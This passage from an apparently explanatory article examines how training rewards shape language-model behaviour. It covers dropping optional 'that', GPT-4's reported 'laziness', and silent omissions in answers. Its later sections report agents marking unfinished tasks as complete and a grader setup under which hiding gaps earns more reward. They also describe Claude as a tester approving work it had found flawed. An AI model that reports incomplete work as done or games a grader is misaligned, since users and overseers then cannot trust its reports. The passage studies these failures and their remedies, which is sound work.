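| the old house's roof / the roof of the old house | 1 | Only without the KL term |
| all the cookies / all of the cookies | 1 | No, already near its maximum |
| a falling branch hit it / it was hit by a falling branch | Usually 2 | No |
| to catch the train / in order to catch the train | 2 | No |

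The preference spread reliably to other uses of "that", but to only one of the four unrelated choices. Since one of those four had almost no room to change, one out of three is a fairer count. If the model had learned to save tokens wherever possible, it should have shifted most on the choices that save two tokens, but it didn't shift on those at all. It seems to have learned a few specific ways to save tokens and extended them to similar phrases.

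### Bad generalization or a missing reader?

People include an optional "that" more often when the words after it are hard to predict, which probably makes the sentence easier to follow. A reward for correctness and brevity doesn't measure how easy a sentence is to follow. In the trained constructions, always leaving out "that" maximizes this reward, so any loss to the reader comes from what the reward omits.

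The spread to "sure" and "so" doesn't change this much. Those test sentences came from the same kind of task, and the short form would have earned more reward there too if the researchers had trained on them, so the model generalized correctly by the standard of the reward. To produce a misgeneralized habit, a researcher could penalize length only in prompts with a certain heading, then keep the heading and state that length no longer matters.

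Clark and colleagues suspect that similar pressures make current commercial models' writing harder to read. They translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but replaces the wording. Compared with the translations, the originals had more relative clauses without "that" and fewer with it. In Olmo, an open model family with known training stages, the overall differences between originals and translations grew from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model. This fits their hypothesis, but the stages differ in much more than pressure on length. The trend is also not uniform, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features.

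### "Lazy" models whose training nobody outside can see

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, for example by leaving placeholders in code it had previously written in full. OpenAI replied that it hadn't changed the model since November 11 and hadn't intended any such change. In January 2024, it released a version meant to reduce the problem.

One popular theory held that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less in December. Anyone could test this by changing the date given to the model, whereas most complaints about laziness don't identify a cue to vary. Rob Lynch, a developer, ran this test and found that the model's answers were about 5% shorter with a December date than with a May date. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist, tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference.

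Ma and Liu tried to measure omissions directly. Besides the 1,000-word analysis, they asked GPT-4o to cover five topics in quantum physics, and it left out two. They also asked it for 8 to 10 challenges in AI alignment, and it listed five, with no note that any were missing. A DeepSeek model wrote 152 words in response to the physics request, compared with 414 when told to be exhaustive.

These results are fragile. Each figure apparently comes from a single answer, and the exhaustive condition also used more random sampling, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference. The exhaustive version of the alignment list was shorter, at 269 words instead of 299. Ma and Liu scored completeness largely by looking for keywords, and the list with five of at least eight items scored 0.90 out of 1.

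Ma and Liu suggest that human raters taught the models to prefer brevity, which is possible but untested. Models can also omit things without any pressure to be brief. If a model follows each of ten instructions 90% of the time, independently, it will follow all ten only 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions in about 15% of cases. If failures were independent, that would require a success rate of about 83% on each instruction.

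Researchers can't tell from a missing item whether the model saved effort under a length penalty, followed an outdated cue or lost track of the request unless they know the training reward. The cause may also lie outside the model, as with the Claude Code complaints of early 2026. Anthropic found that its API, through which developers call the model directly, was unaffected, so a researcher testing the model there would have found nothing wrong.

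### Work that is unfinished and reported as done

GPT-4o's five-item list is worse for a user than an answer clearly marked as incomplete. The models that refused long requests in *LIFEBench* often cited the length or a platform limit. Those reasons may be false, but the user still learns that something is missing. When Qwen3.7-Max quit its research task after 65 seconds, its message made clear that only the first stage was complete, so a person could have told it to continue.

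Suppose a user needs the last part of an answer 20% of the time, and writing it uses tokens worth 0.10. If the model stops early and says so, a user who needs the rest asks for it, which uses the same 0.10 in tokens and loses another 0.10 to the delay. The expected loss from stopping is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, which is better than the 0.10 from always finishing.

Now suppose the model doesn't mention the gap, and only half of the users who need the missing part notice. The others rely on an incomplete answer and lose 2. The expected loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.22, more than twice the 0.10 it would have taken to finish. Stopping early is therefore calibrated here only if the model discloses the gap. Users who know that a model sometimes hides gaps also have to spend time checking its complete answers.

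Agents sometimes report unfinished work as done. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent marked the task complete. In one of these, the agent delivered a partial file with 49 answers and had almost 4.95 million tokens left. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from a point where the work was incomplete but still fixable, and allowed them three more tool calls. Under an ordinary controller, agents ended 40 of 66 runs without support for their result. Under a stricter rule that made stopping depend on evidence, they ended none of 66 runs this way.

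The stricter rule didn't necessarily get more work finished. On three kinds of fault that were new to the system, there were no premature endings under the stricter rule, compared with 6 in 18 runs under the ordinary controller. But almost the same number of runs ended with a properly supported result, 31 of 36 compared with 30 of 36. On those faults, the stricter rule mainly prevented false reports of completion.

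A training reward can favor hiding unfinished work. Suppose a grader gives 0 for work it finds incomplete and 1 otherwise, but detects undisclosed gaps only 60% of the time. An agent that leaves work unfinished gets 0 if it admits this and 0.4 on average if it reports success. Reporting success therefore gets a higher reward, even though it is worse for the user.

An agent may also report success because it misjudges its own work. Anthropic's post on long-running apps describes agents that confidently praised obviously mediocre work. When Claude acted as a tester, it sometimes found real problems and then reasoned its way into approving the work anyway. Anthropic got better results by having a separate agent check the work and tuning that agent over several rounds to be skeptical. Rewarding an agent for admitting gaps would help only if it can tell that its work is incomplete.
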